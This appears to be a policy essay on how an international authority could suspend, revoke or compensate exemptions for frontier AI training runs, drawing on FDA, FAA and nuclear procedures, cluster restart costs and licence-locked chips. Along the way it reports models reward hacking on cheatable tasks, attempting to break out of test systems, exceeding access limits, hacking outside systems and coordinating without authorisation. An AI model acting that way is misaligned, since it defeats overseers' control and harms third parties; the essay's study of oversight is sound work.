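Evidence from one laboratory can cast doubt on another's training. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to look for similar problems, which is how it found the three incidents it reported.

Anthropic later trained a model on 80 tasks it knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test system and attack other systems. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models. Earlier in the year, the company had flagged more than a tenth of its regular training tasks for cheating or other faults, so the problem is probably not rare.

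Suppose Anthropic had published that result while the medical company was halfway through its run. The authority would need to know whether the company's training tasks had the same flaw, and inspectors could check the task files to find out. If some tasks were flawed, the company could remove them and take an extra test. As in section 187, the new terms would apply to everyone who uses the method. Revocation would be fair only if no change of terms could make the training acceptable. A rule that applied to every holder would also make it harder for a government to use one research paper against a rival's laboratory.

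### The word "worrisome"

The MIRI draft's only standard for abilities and behaviour is that the Technical Body may pause a run if monitoring reveals something "worrisome". It doesn't define how serious the problem must be, how sure the inspectors must be, or whether good safeguards can make a dangerous ability acceptable. It also sets no baseline for comparison, though a snapshot that can write cyberattacks is less alarming if models already on sale can do the same.

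The word would cover nearly every event in OpenAI's year, including the message board in May and the mere possibility in August that Astra was dangerous. It would also cover the agent of 20 September, which first used its new connection to ask a chatbot a test question about the capital of France.

There are good reasons not to limit revocation to a closed list of grounds. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, and that humanity might not be able to recover from a failure by a very advanced system. A closed list would also miss surprises, such as agents setting up their own message board, which few people drafting a treaty in 2025 would have thought to include.

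A word as broad as "worrisome" is easier to defend as grounds for a short pause than for a revocation. But the draft sets no time limit on the pause, so it could outlast a sixty-day exemption. The holder would also struggle to contest the order without a standard to argue from. A government that wanted to stop a rival's run could call almost anything worrisome, and the rival could veto the pause on equally loose grounds.

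The agreement could use a broad term for the grounds for brief suspensions and give examples of what it covers. OpenAI's technical report lists some behaviours that its staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting past another organisation's security controls. The company also plans three levels of response to misbehaviour in reinforcement learning: immediate containment, correction during training and correction before the next run. Revocation would need narrower wording, such as "a second escape after the holder has certified a repair".

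### Stopping a harmless run or missing a dangerous one

An authority can stop a run that is harmless or miss one that is dangerous. Broad wording leads to more of the first error, and narrow wording to more of the second. Applied to OpenAI in 2026, four possible wordings would have allowed a stop on very different dates:

| Wording of the ground | Models | When OpenAI had the evidence |
|---|---|---|
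| A model got past a limit on its access | Research models | Late May |
| A model broke into an outsider's systems | Research models | 20 July |
| Nobody can rule out a critical cyber ability | Astra | 7 August |
| A model has a critical cyber ability | Astra | 1 September |

The broader wording would have allowed a stop about eight weeks earlier for the research models and 25 days earlier for Astra, but these are both cases where the suspicion proved correct. Nobody publishes an incident report about a harmless run that a broad rule would have stopped, so the 2026 record makes broad grounds look better than they are.

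Some of the misses were errors of judgement that no wording would have prevented. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signals. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed its monitors' correct flags on training tasks as false alarms.

Caution also costs money. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports expert estimates that the computation used to investigate the July hack probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models, and it warns customers that the safety checks will sometimes stop legitimate work.

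Since August, OpenAI's rule has been that after the most serious kind of alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which seems right for a short halt. The rule still depends on people and software following it. On 20 September, the run did not stop automatically, although OpenAI had expected it to, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

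A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much proof each response needs. Stopping is worthwhile when

**p × L > (1 − p) × C**

where p is the probability that the model is dangerous, L is the harm that stopping would prevent, and C is the cost of stopping a harmless run. In the earlier example, a three-day halt costs about $3.6 million. If a dangerous model would do $1 billion of damage, the halt is worthwhile at any probability above about 0.4%. Revocation could cost the holder far more, and it prevents less additional harm once training has already stopped, so it needs a much higher probability. The formula is no help if the possible loss is human extinction. Almost any probability then justifies stopping, and the authority should not have granted the exemption in the first place.

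Test results can mislead officials about how likely a snapshot is to be dangerous. Suppose ten of every 1,000 snapshots are dangerous, and a test catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 59 snapshots, of which only nine, or 15%, are dangerous. If the authority also requires a second, independent test with the same error rates, about three-quarters of the snapshots that fail both will be dangerous. However, requiring both failures means missing about two of the ten dangerous snapshots instead of one.

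These rates are invented, and real tests may share blind spots. Still, the authority could reasonably suspend a run after one failed test and revoke the exemption only if a second kind of evidence supports it. Most companies that failed the first test would have a harmless model, so the authority should run the second test quickly.

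## Notice, hearings and emergency orders

A single failed test may well be a false alarm, so the company will want a hearing before the authority ends its exemption. Due process, the legal minimum standard of fairness, usually requires officials to tell the company which facts they rely on, let it respond or fix the problem, leave the decision to someone impartial, and give reasons.

These procedures take time, and a frontier training run is short. If the company with the 29-day run had twenty days to answer a notice and kept training, it could complete more than two-thirds of the run before its answer was due.

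### The ordinary rule is to warn first

Section 558(c), the American rule that keeps some licences in force while a renewal is pending, also covers revocation. Before suspending or revoking a licence, an agency must give the holder written notice of the facts or conduct at issue and a chance to "demonstrate or achieve compliance", according to the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*. The holder can therefore keep its licence by showing that it did nothing wrong or by fixing the fault. For example, *Opportunity for compliance*, a rule of ATF, the US agency that regulates explosives, gives holders of explosives licences 15 days to respond. Under a similar rule in a training pause, a company that had skipped an evaluation checkpoint could keep its exemption by taking the test late.

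The agency may skip the warning in cases of "willfulness", or if public health, interest or safety requires it. The first exception makes sense because a second chance does little for someone who broke the rules on purpose. The second could leave the warning requirement with no practical effect under a training pause, since an authority could plausibly cite safety every time. Negotiators would need to specify which dangers justify skipping the warning, and state that the holder still gets a hearing afterwards.

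European law states the same idea more broadly. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would affect them adversely. They may also see their own file, subject to confidentiality and business secrecy, and the institution must give reasons for its decision. The Charter allows proportionate limits on its rights, so in an emergency it would probably be acceptable to hold the hearing shortly after the stop instead of before it.

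In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), the US Supreme Court set out three factors for deciding how much procedure the Constitution requires:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the likely value of extra safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Officials stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without holding a hearing first. The US Supreme Court allowed this, partly because he could have a full hearing later and would get back pay if he won.

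An international authority would not automatically come under either the Charter or the US Constitution, but the three factors are a useful guide. The private interest in a halted run is large but mostly financial. The risk of error may be high, since 85% of the snapshots that failed a single test in the invented figures above were harmless. The public interest in stopping a dangerous model at once is very strong. Together, these factors favour allowing a short suspension without a hearing but requiring a hearing before any revocation. The authority can add the lost days to the exemption, which is the equivalent of back pay.

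### Three procedures that act first

Three American agencies, which regulate drugs, aviation and nuclear materials, already stop risky activities before hearing objections. Their rules are law, but they apply to AI only by analogy.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can place a "clinical hold" on an experimental drug trial, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) defines as an order to delay a proposed study or suspend one under way. According to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures Clinical Hold*, the agency first tries to settle the problem by discussion, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. It can order the hold by telephone. During a hold, no new patients may start the drug, and those already taking it must usually stop. NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024) notes that the FDA may let some continue if the benefits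 outweigh the risks. An AI authority could similarly let a laboratory run safety tests on a model it is not allowed to train.

The trial's sponsor seeks to end the hold by answering the FDA's concerns. The agency then has 30 days to reply, but this period starts only when the sponsor's response is complete (FDA, 1998). Officials could therefore delay a reply by finding gaps in the response. In 2018 the FDA set a timeframe for telling sponsors that their response is incomplete (Pink Sheet, *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises*, 2018). If the FDA misses its 30-day deadline, the trial stays on hold.

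The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can revoke the certificates of pilots, airlines and others. It must normally hear from the holder first, and an appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, suspends the order. But under the U.S. Code's *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates* (2020), an order takes effect at once if the FAA tells the NTSB that an emergency exists. The holder can then contest the emergency and the revocation on separate timetables. The holder can also waive the fast timetable for the revocation appeal to get more time to prepare, according to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*.

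The NRC can make an order to a nuclear licensee effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the violation was wilful. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Orders*, the licensee can argue that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The licensee has to produce some evidence for this, but the NRC's staff must then persuade a presiding officer that adequate evidence supports the order (NRC 2015).

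| | Clinical hold | Aviation emergency order | Immediately effective nuclear order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written grounds | Within 30 days | In the order | In the order |
| First challenge | Whenever the sponsor is ready | Within 2 days, to dispute the emergency | Within 20 days, to dispute the immediate effect |
| Reply | Within 30 days of a complete response | NTSB rules within 5 days | Staff reply within 5 days; the ruling has no fixed deadline |
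| Main case | No fixed deadline | Appeal within 10 days, hearing within 30, final decision within 60 | Answer under oath and demand for a hearing within 20 days; no fixed deadline for the hearing |
| Who can lift the order early | The FDA | The NTSB | The Commission itself |

None of these procedures would fit a sixty-day exemption without changes. The FDA's two 30-day periods would take all sixty days, and the aviation appeal could take just as long. A nuclear hearing could take much longer, since the *Model Milestones* in the Code of Federal Regulations still have steps left 100 days after the order.

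The clinical hold is the closest match in purpose, because it stops an experiment without accusing anyone of misconduct, but the FDA reviews its own decision to impose one. The nuclear procedure has a similar weakness, because a presiding officer's ruling in the licensee's favour has no effect until the Commission agrees. Of the three, only the aviation procedure lets a separate agency restore the holder's permission within days.

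### What the aviation record shows about early review

That power has helped pilots less than one might expect. Congress created the five-day review in 2000, after the FAA grounded Bob Hoover, a well-known aerobatic pilot. AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”* reports that 24 certificate holders asked for the review in its first six months and none got an order lifted. Six failed on procedural points, such as leaving out a copy of the order.

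The main obstacle to lifting an emergency order is that the judge must assume the FAA's factual allegations are true. One of the 24 was an aircraft dispatcher named Baird, whose training records the FAA doubted. She sent it further certified records and heard nothing for about five months, until the FAA suspended her certificate by emergency order. The judge found this "quite dismaying" but upheld the order because he had to accept the FAA's claim about her qualifications. When AVweb's writer asked the judge what would ever justify lifting an order, he struggled to think of anything. The writer clearly sides with the pilots, and six months is a short trial, but the outcome of Baird's case follows directly from the rule.

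The FAA defends the assumption on the grounds that five days is too short to establish facts and that the whole case ends within sixty days anyway. The NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012) records this argument and the replies to it. A transport union wanted the FAA to show that it was likely to win the main case, and an association of aviation lawyers wanted the FAA to hand over its investigation report with the order. The NTSB kept the assumption, mainly because it had too few staff to drop it, according to AVweb's *NBAA “Disappointed” In Safety Board Action*. The current Code of Federal Regulations' *Petition for review of Administrator's determination of emergency* does let the holder submit evidence about whether there is an emergency.

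The time problem is less serious for AI because a second laboratory can repeat a failed test on the same snapshot, whereas a judge can't rerun a flight. The repeat might fit within the three days that the earlier example allowed for testing. Being able to repeat the test is a good reason to copy the nuclear standard of adequate evidence and leave out the assumption of truth.

Figures on outcomes look better for the FAA. GAO's *FAA's Use of Emergency Orders to Revoke or Suspend Operating Certificates* (1998), by the investigative office of the US Congress, covers 3,742 cases that began with an emergency order and closed in fiscal years 1990 to 1997:

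| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate revoked or suspended | 2,900 | 77% |
| FAA took no action | 170 | 5% |
| FAA's action reversed | 52 | 1% |
| Other, such as expiry or a passed re-examination | 620 | 17% |

The reversal rate of about 1% is only limited evidence that acting before a hearing rarely harms the innocent, because the table doesn't show how many holders appealed. The FAA also issued half of its orders more than about four months after learning of the violation. An AI authority that acted within hours, after one failed test, would surely make more mistakes. Appeals can also change results, and in 2002 certificate holders won 15 of the 61 they took to the full NTSB, according to AVweb's *Reviewing NTSB Appeals in 2002*. That count covers air safety cases of every kind.

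### An illustrative timetable for a training run

The timetable below is an illustration for the sixty-day exemption. It is not taken from any law or draft agreement, and its deadlines are much shorter than those in the procedures it borrows from.

| Time | Step | Borrowed from |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The authority orders a suspension by telephone or secure message. The company saves a snapshot and stops training | Clinical holds |
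| Hour 24 | The authority sends written grounds: the test result or event, the term of the exemption it concerns, and any repair it would accept | Section 558(c) |
| Day 3 | Last day for the company to ask an independent panel to lift the suspension | Aviation |
| Day 6 | The panel rules. The authority must show adequate evidence | Aviation for the deadline, nuclear orders for the standard |
| Day 7 | The company sends its full answer and any proposed repair | Nuclear orders |
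| Day 10 | The panel holds a one-day hearing on disputed facts and reports to the authority | Aviation |
| Day 14 | The authority lifts the suspension, amends the exemption or revokes it, with written reasons | Clinical holds |
| End of day 14 | If the authority has not decided, the suspension lapses | The thirty-day limit on emergency threshold changes in the MIRI draft |

If the authority thought the company's answer was incomplete, it would have to say so within a day, and the day 14 deadline would not change. One day is a realistic length for a hearing, since the NTSB says its hearings typically last one or two days.

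Fourteen days will sometimes be too few. OpenAI's assessment of Astra, for example, took 25 days. The panel could allow one fourteen-day extension if the authority showed what it still had to find out. If an investigation needed months, the authority would have to decide on the evidence it had when the extension ended.

The automatic lapse of a suspension is the most debatable step, and none of the three American procedures has one. Without a time limit, officials could in effect revoke an exemption by suspending it and then doing nothing. The lapse is consistent with the earlier argument that an exemption should end if the authority fails to answer a renewal request, because a suspended holder still has some of its permission left, while a holder asking for renewal has used it up.

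However, a lapse lets a dangerous run restart if officials deadlock. Under the MIRI draft, the United States or China could veto a revocation and wait for the suspension to lapse on day 14. To reduce this risk, the agreement could let the suspension lapse but keep every condition of the exemption in force. A model that had failed an evaluation checkpoint would still have to pass before training resumed. The lapse would then mostly help companies that the authority had stopped on suspicion, which seems fair. If suspicion of a catastrophic ability remained after 28 days, negotiators might reasonably prefer to keep the run on hold, but they should write that exception down in advance.

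Days under suspension should also not count toward the exemption's term. With its planned tests, the run in the example would finish on day 41, so it could still finish by day 60 after a fourteen-day suspension. A 28-day suspension would push the finish to day 69. If the exemption still ended on day 60, the company would lose about nine days of training, or nearly a third of its budget, even if the authority had been wrong to suspend the run.

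An impartial panel is harder to find. The NTSB can check the FAA because it is a separate agency with no stake in the FAA being right. Both governments on the MIRI draft's Executive Council would have a stake in almost any large training run, and few other countries have enough experts. The parties could appoint a pool of reviewers for fixed terms and draw three by lot for each case, so that nobody could choose a panel with a particular company in mind.

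### Secret evidence and trade secrets

A hearing about a model would involve secrets on both sides. The company would have to reveal code, training data and test results, possibly to inspectors from a rival country. The authority might rely on intelligence about a theft of weights, or on test questions that would become useless if the company could train on them. Some evidence would itself be dangerous, such as model output that gives working instructions for making a virus.

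Closed hearings would protect most trade secrets. The panel could examine the code at the company's own site, and the authority could publish its reasons with the technical details removed. Withholding evidence from the company itself would be harder to justify, because the company can't answer allegations it hasn't seen.

The EU's Court of Justice considered the use of secret evidence in the Kadi case, which ended in 2013. The EU had frozen Kadi's assets because it suspected him of supporting terrorism. The Court accepted that security might justify keeping evidence from him and suggested giving him a summary as one alternative. But it ruled that officials couldn't rely on evidence they also refused to show the judges.

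A similar rule would work for a training run. The panel would see everything, and the company would at least get a summary specific enough to answer. After a failed test, the authority could disclose the score, the type of task and a few sample answers, and keep the remaining questions secret. A suspension of a few days could rest on evidence that only the panel had seen. Revocation should require more, because otherwise a government could end a rival's run with an intelligence report that the company could not challenge. The drawback is that an intelligence service may sometimes prefer to let a run continue rather than risk exposing its source.

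### Whether a hearing gives a dangerous run time to finish

Some people will object to any hearing because a dangerous model keeps getting more capable while lawyers argue. They would be right under the ordinary rule of warning first. If the company in the example kept training during fourteen days of argument, it would use about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly half its budget and twenty-four times the limit for everyone else.

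If the training run is suspended immediately, the company gains nothing by prolonging the case, because the model doesn't improve in the meantime. The company then has a reason to want a quick decision. The authority and governments that oppose the run now have the incentive to delay, which is another argument for firm deadlines.

The delay before the order is probably the greater danger. AOPA's *The FAA is declaring emergencies to get priority handling from the NTSB*, by a lawyer writing for a pilots' association, criticizes the agency for letting investigations drag on for months or years and then declaring an emergency. An AI authority that did the same would be unfair to the company and would also fail to stop the training, since the run would finish long before the order arrived. The panel should be able to ask why officials waited, but it would be a mistake to lift a suspension for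 the delay alone, because a model that was worrying three weeks ago is probably more capable now.

The company also keeps its latest snapshot throughout the hearing, so the suspension order would have to forbid copying it, moving it or continuing to train from it elsewhere. Inspectors would need a way to check compliance.

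## Stopping a training run in progress

Large training runs often stop and restart because hardware fails, so a developer that receives a suspension order already has the tools to obey it. *MoFa* (2025) reports that the 16,384 H100 chips training the largest version of Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. After such a failure, the developer resumes training from a saved snapshot.

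### What a stopped run leaves behind

A snapshot holds the weights, the optimiser state and the seeds of the program's random number generators. The optimiser is the part of the training program that decides how far to adjust each weight. Its state is a record of recent adjustments and usually takes up several times as much space as the weights. To resume the run, the program also needs its position in the training data, so that it doesn't skip or repeat any. Anyone who only wants to use the model needs just the weights.

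A planned stop loses almost nothing, because the program can finish its current step, save a snapshot and exit. A sudden stop, such as a power cut, loses all work since the last snapshot. According to *PHOENIX* (2026), the largest runs commonly save to permanent storage every 100 steps, and a step takes about 20 seconds, so a sudden stop could lose up to 33 minutes of work. On the 50,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, that is about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the permitted run. Some developers have saved more often. Training for Google's 2022 model PaLM saved a snapshot to memory every ten minutes, according to *GoCkpt* (2025).

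Restarting takes longer on bigger clusters. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, timed the steps at Meta:

- Finding working chips takes up to five minutes if the job has given all of its chips back, and much less if spares are waiting.
- Reconnecting the chips to each other takes 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000.
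- Loading the software and the snapshot takes about the same time at any size. *FFTrainer* (2025) explains that this has to wait until the connections are back.
- The first training step can take several minutes.

Restarting a run on 100,000 chips takes up to ten minutes. That delay is trivial after a two-week suspension, but it is a serious problem for Meta, because a cluster of that size has a failure every 18 minutes and would spend more than half its time recovering. Meta therefore divided the chips into groups of thousands, so that the others keep training while one group restarts. This raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%.

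This setup also makes a run harder to stop from outside. Meta puts the groups in different buildings, and the run is designed to survive the loss of one group, so an inspector who found one hall shut down could not conclude that training had ended. A suspension order should name the run and every site it uses.

The holder should also keep the second-to-last snapshot. Faulty chips sometimes corrupt the numbers in a model without triggering an alarm, and Meta's investigations of such cases took from several hours to several days. If the last snapshot turned out to be damaged and no earlier one had been kept, the holder would have nothing sound to resume from, and the testers would have examined a broken model.

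### The cost of waiting

The daily cost of idle chips is the number of chips × the hourly rent × 24. The rent for an H100 rose from just under $2 an hour in January 2026 to nearly $3 in August, according to figures from the data firm Silicon Data cited in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). At $3 an hour, leaving the 50,000-chip cluster idle costs $3.6 million a day.

Chip rental prices vary a lot with the terms. Akash Network, which has an interest in the subject because it sells computing, quotes a March price of $2.35 an hour for one-year contracts from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reported that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price to $4.50 an hour, effective 1 October. A company renting 50,000 chips would probably pay closer to the contract price.

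| Price per chip-hour | One idle day | A 14-day suspension | The whole 29-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.35 (one-year contract, March) | $2.8 million | $39 million | $82 million |
| $3.00 (market rent, August) | $3.6 million | $50 million | $104 million |
| $4.50 (on demand, October) | $5.4 million | $76 million | $157 million |

Whatever the rental price, each idle day adds about 3.4% to the rent for the run, and a 14-day suspension adds almost half. Stopping and restarting would cost much less, about $108,000 at the August rent if the run lost 33 minutes of work and took ten minutes to recover.

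At the August rent, a three-day halt costs $10.8 million, three times the earlier figure based on 2024 prices. In the earlier example of a model that would do $1 billion of damage, the minimum probability of danger that justifies a halt therefore rises from about 0.4% to about 1.1%, which is still low.

A company can reduce the loss by using the chips for something else. Rising rents make this easier, and Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports separate data that also shows H100 rents rising, by 35% since January. But a company that gives up rented chips in a tight market may not get 50,000 of them back when the suspension ends. For a stop of a few days, it would probably leave them idle or run its own smaller jobs on them. A company that owns its chips doesn't run this risk, and its loss is the value of the work they could have done.

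### From a cap on growth to termination

An authority doesn't have to choose between letting the run continue and ending it. It could order any of five stops, and each leaves the company with different rights:

| Order | What the company may still do | How an inspector could check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further growth in compute | Train at the present rate | Records of chip-hours, number formats and power use | The model keeps improving |
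| Freeze at a snapshot | Run safety tests on the model | Fingerprint of the file; power and network records | Another copy could be training elsewhere |
| Sealed storage | Nothing with the model | List of all copies, seals, jointly held keys, site visits | Copies missing from the list |
| Release of the chips | Other lawful work on the same chips | Software that classifies workloads; site visits | Training disguised as other work |
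| Termination | Nothing under this exemption | Repeated visits and records after the run has closed | The checks have no natural end |

A cap on growth suits a dispute about paperwork, but it does little about a dangerous model, since the cluster would still add 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP a day. A freeze seems the right default for a suspension, because testers can keep working while the model stays the same. Sealed storage makes more sense after a theft, or if running the model is itself dangerous. Either a freeze or sealed storage can be combined with releasing the chips, which would save the company most of the cost of waiting.

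The fingerprint in the table is a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. If the file changes, so does the code. An inspector could record the hash when training stops and compute it again a week later. A match would show that this file had not changed, but the inspector would learn nothing about any second copy.

Several copies of the training state may exist even if the company is honest. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps recent changes in each machine's own memory and in the memory of neighbouring machines, and moves full snapshots to remote storage. A freeze or a seal has to cover all three places. The order should let the company write the latest state to storage before clearing the machines' memory, since clearing the memory first would destroy the version that alarmed the testers.

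*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips, and several of the simplest would work for these checks today. For example, cloud providers' usage records already include power draw. At 700 watts each, 50,000 H100s draw about 35 megawatts, so a full stop would show up on an electricity meter. The meter would be much less useful once the company put the chips to other work, because serving a popular chatbot also takes a lot of power.

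Classification software is meant to fill that gap by analyzing patterns in power, network traffic and memory use. In one set of tests it identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against a company trying to fool it. A pause like the one in the MIRI draft would require detecting training even without exemptions, since Scher and colleagues want monitors to check whether chips are running existing models or training new ones.

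Inspectors might also want proof that the company has handed over its actual final snapshot rather than an older, less capable one. One proposal is to replay part of the training from an earlier snapshot and check whether it produces the same weights. Ansari thinks this needs more research. Meta achieved exact repetition on single machines, but only by switching off some of the software that makes training fast. Until the method is ready, inspectors would be safer collecting hashes at regular intervals throughout the run, before anyone has a reason to cheat. Site visits need no new technology, but they are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring.

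### Chips that run only with a licence

All of these checks detect training after an order to stop. Under offline licensing, a chip would instead stop by itself when its licence ran out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) names three parts of such a system: a licence that allows a certain amount of work, a meter that counts the work, and a throttling action that slows or stops the chip when the allowance is gone.

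Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, sets out a simple version. It works as follows:

1. The regulator writes a small file that names one chip, gives the licence a number and states how many clock cycles the chip may run. It signs the file with a secret key.
2. The chip checks that the signature is genuine, that the file is meant for this chip and that it has not used the licence before.
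3. The chip records the licence as used and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. The allowance falls as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it refuses to compute.

Petrie's example licence is for 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Each chip in the 29-day run would need five licences. To suspend the run, the authority would stop issuing licences.

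A licence already on the chip stays valid. If the authority decided to stop the run a day after issuing a week's worth of licences, the cluster could do another 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the whole run, before it halted. Daily licences would cut that to about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. But in one version of the design, each used licence takes up a little permanent memory, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits, so daily licences could use them up within months. Frequent licences also mean more administration, and one late licence file could stop a conventional run, which needs all its chips working at once. It would be sensible to use daily licences to supplement a direct order to stop, which the company would have to obey within minutes.

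Counting clock cycles also measures time rather than training, so a company could again double its operations per cycle by switching to 8-bit numbers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a budget in FLOP, which an outside authority would renew. This would limit compute directly if the meter were trustworthy. The H100 already has counters of this kind, but they are designed for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat.

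*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a more secure design, with thousands of small locks spread across each chip. Each lock controls an essential function and has its own allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on. An attacker would have to defeat most of the locks without breaking the chip. Putting 10,000 locks on an H100 would take less than 1% of its transistors.

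#### How close these chips are

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a basic version could reach existing chips within a year through an update to their built-in software, and that a more secure version built into new chips would take two to four years. Intel already sells licences that unlock features on some of its processors, so the basic idea is commercially practical, though a government has far more to gain from secretly training a frontier model than a customer has from cheating Intel.

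Ansari's April 2026 assessment is more cautious. He says built-in off-switches and meters need research and development, and cites an estimate that chips with meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. On that estimate, a pause that began in 2027 would have to rely on inspectors, company records and cloud providers until the 2030s. The older, simpler update might help sooner, but it offers less protection against someone who has the chips in their own building.

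The design papers describe several other weaknesses. Someone could steal the regulator's secret key and use it to issue licences, or tamper with the meter. A company could stockpile licences and use them after the regulator stopped issuing more. Petrie suggests making the company prove that it has used its old licences before it gets new ones. Chips without locks would remain in use for years, and someone could copy a snapshot trained on locked chips to them.

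Somebody also has to control the key. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers chips whose rules expire unless a group of governments signs an update. A companion report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), suggests a new update every three months, which is too slow for a sixty-day exemption. If the governments couldn't agree on an update, every chip would lock. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of governments, such as a majority, extend the old rules.

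The MIRI draft's Executive Council has only two members, the United States and China, so a majority rule would still require both signatures, and either country could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, either country could keep its own laboratory running. Separate licences for exempted runs would at least confine a deadlock to those runs, without affecting hospitals and ordinary businesses.

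### Stopping before the safety training

Because safety training usually comes late, an order to stop on day 20 could leave a model with extensive knowledge and few or no safeguards. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, state that safety training constrains a model's outputs but leaves its capability intact, which suggests that much of the danger exists before that training starts. Their statement is about safeguards in general and is not a test of halted models, and the rest of the argument is inference.

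A model halted partway through training may be less dangerous than it sounds. Before post-training, it mostly continues whatever text it receives, and it is poor at long tasks that require planning or tool use. Developers also tend to make smaller updates to the model's weights near the end of a run, which improves the result, so a snapshot from the middle is often weaker than the share of computation completed would suggest.

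But someone with the weights could add much of what is missing, and the MIRI draft allows small further runs without approval. A thief could train a raw model to follow instructions without ever teaching it to refuse any. They could probably also train the refusals out of a finished model, so waiting to stop the run until after safety training gives little protection against theft. It gives more protection against careless employees and ordinary customers, who use the model without retraining it.

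None of this is a good reason to delay a stop, because each extra day of training adds to the model's knowledge as well as bringing the safeguards closer. A sealed model needs no safety training, since nobody is running it. If the company wants to use the snapshot, the authority could allow a small, separate compute budget for supervised safety training. The MIRI draft's limit for post-training, 10^23 FLOP, would give the cluster about 84 minutes, and whether that is enough would depend on the model. The budget would need limits on how it is used, because training a model to refuse some requests also tends to teach it to understand and carry out others. The testers would have to examine the model again afterwards, both for what it can do and for how it behaves.

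## Compensation under national law

A company whose exemption is revoked may already have spent tens of millions of dollars on a model it can no longer finish. Whether it can recover any of that from a government depends largely on whether the law treats the exemption as property, which governments usually have to pay for if they take it, or as a privilege, which they can often withdraw without compensation.

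A company's claim to compensation also depends on how its exemption ends. If the exemption expires, the company has had everything the authority granted, so it has little to claim for. If the authority refuses to renew it, a court would probably award money only if the law had promised renewal or officials had encouraged the company to spend in expectation of it. The company has its best claim if the authority revokes the exemption early, because the authority is then taking back part of what it granted. Even then, the company might do better to claim for its chips, its model or its spending than for the exemption itself.

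No court has had to decide a compensation claim of this kind, because no pause is in force. The rulings below concern power stations, pesticides, a fishing boat and a restaurant, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany decided in 2002 to close its nuclear power plants. Parliament gave each plant an allowance of electricity it could still produce, based on a standard life of 32 years, but set no closing dates. Owners could transfer unused allowances to newer plants. In late 2010 a new government added about 1,804 terawatt-hours (TWh) to the allowances, or an average of twelve more years per plant. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, parliament cancelled the addition and set fixed closing dates, the last at the end of 2022.

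The energy companies E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the 2011 law. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of it (*Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016*, 2016). It held that a licence to run a reactor is not property, because the holder cannot freely dispose of it and did not earn it through its own efforts. The allowances were not property in their own right either, but the plants were, and the allowances determined how much the owners could use them.

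The Court also held that the 2011 law did not expropriate the companies, since neither the state nor anyone else acquired what they lost. It only restricted how they could use their plants. Such a restriction still has to be proportionate, and sometimes the state can make it proportionate only by paying. The judges reached different answers for three kinds of loss:

| Loss | Did the state owe a remedy? | Main reason | Paid in 2021 |
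|---|---|---|---|
| The 2010 extension | No | It was a political decision that the companies had not earned, and it lasted only months | Nothing |
| Allowances from 2002 that Vattenfall and RWE could not use before the closing dates | Yes | They made up for the original decision to phase out nuclear power | €2,285 million |
| Investments made because of the 2010 extension | Yes | Parliament had encouraged the companies to invest | €142.5 million |

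The companies could rely on the extension only between 28 October 2010, when parliament passed it, and 16 March 2011, when the environment ministry announced a moratorium. The governing parties had promised longer operation a year before the vote, but a company that invested because of that promise did so at its own risk.

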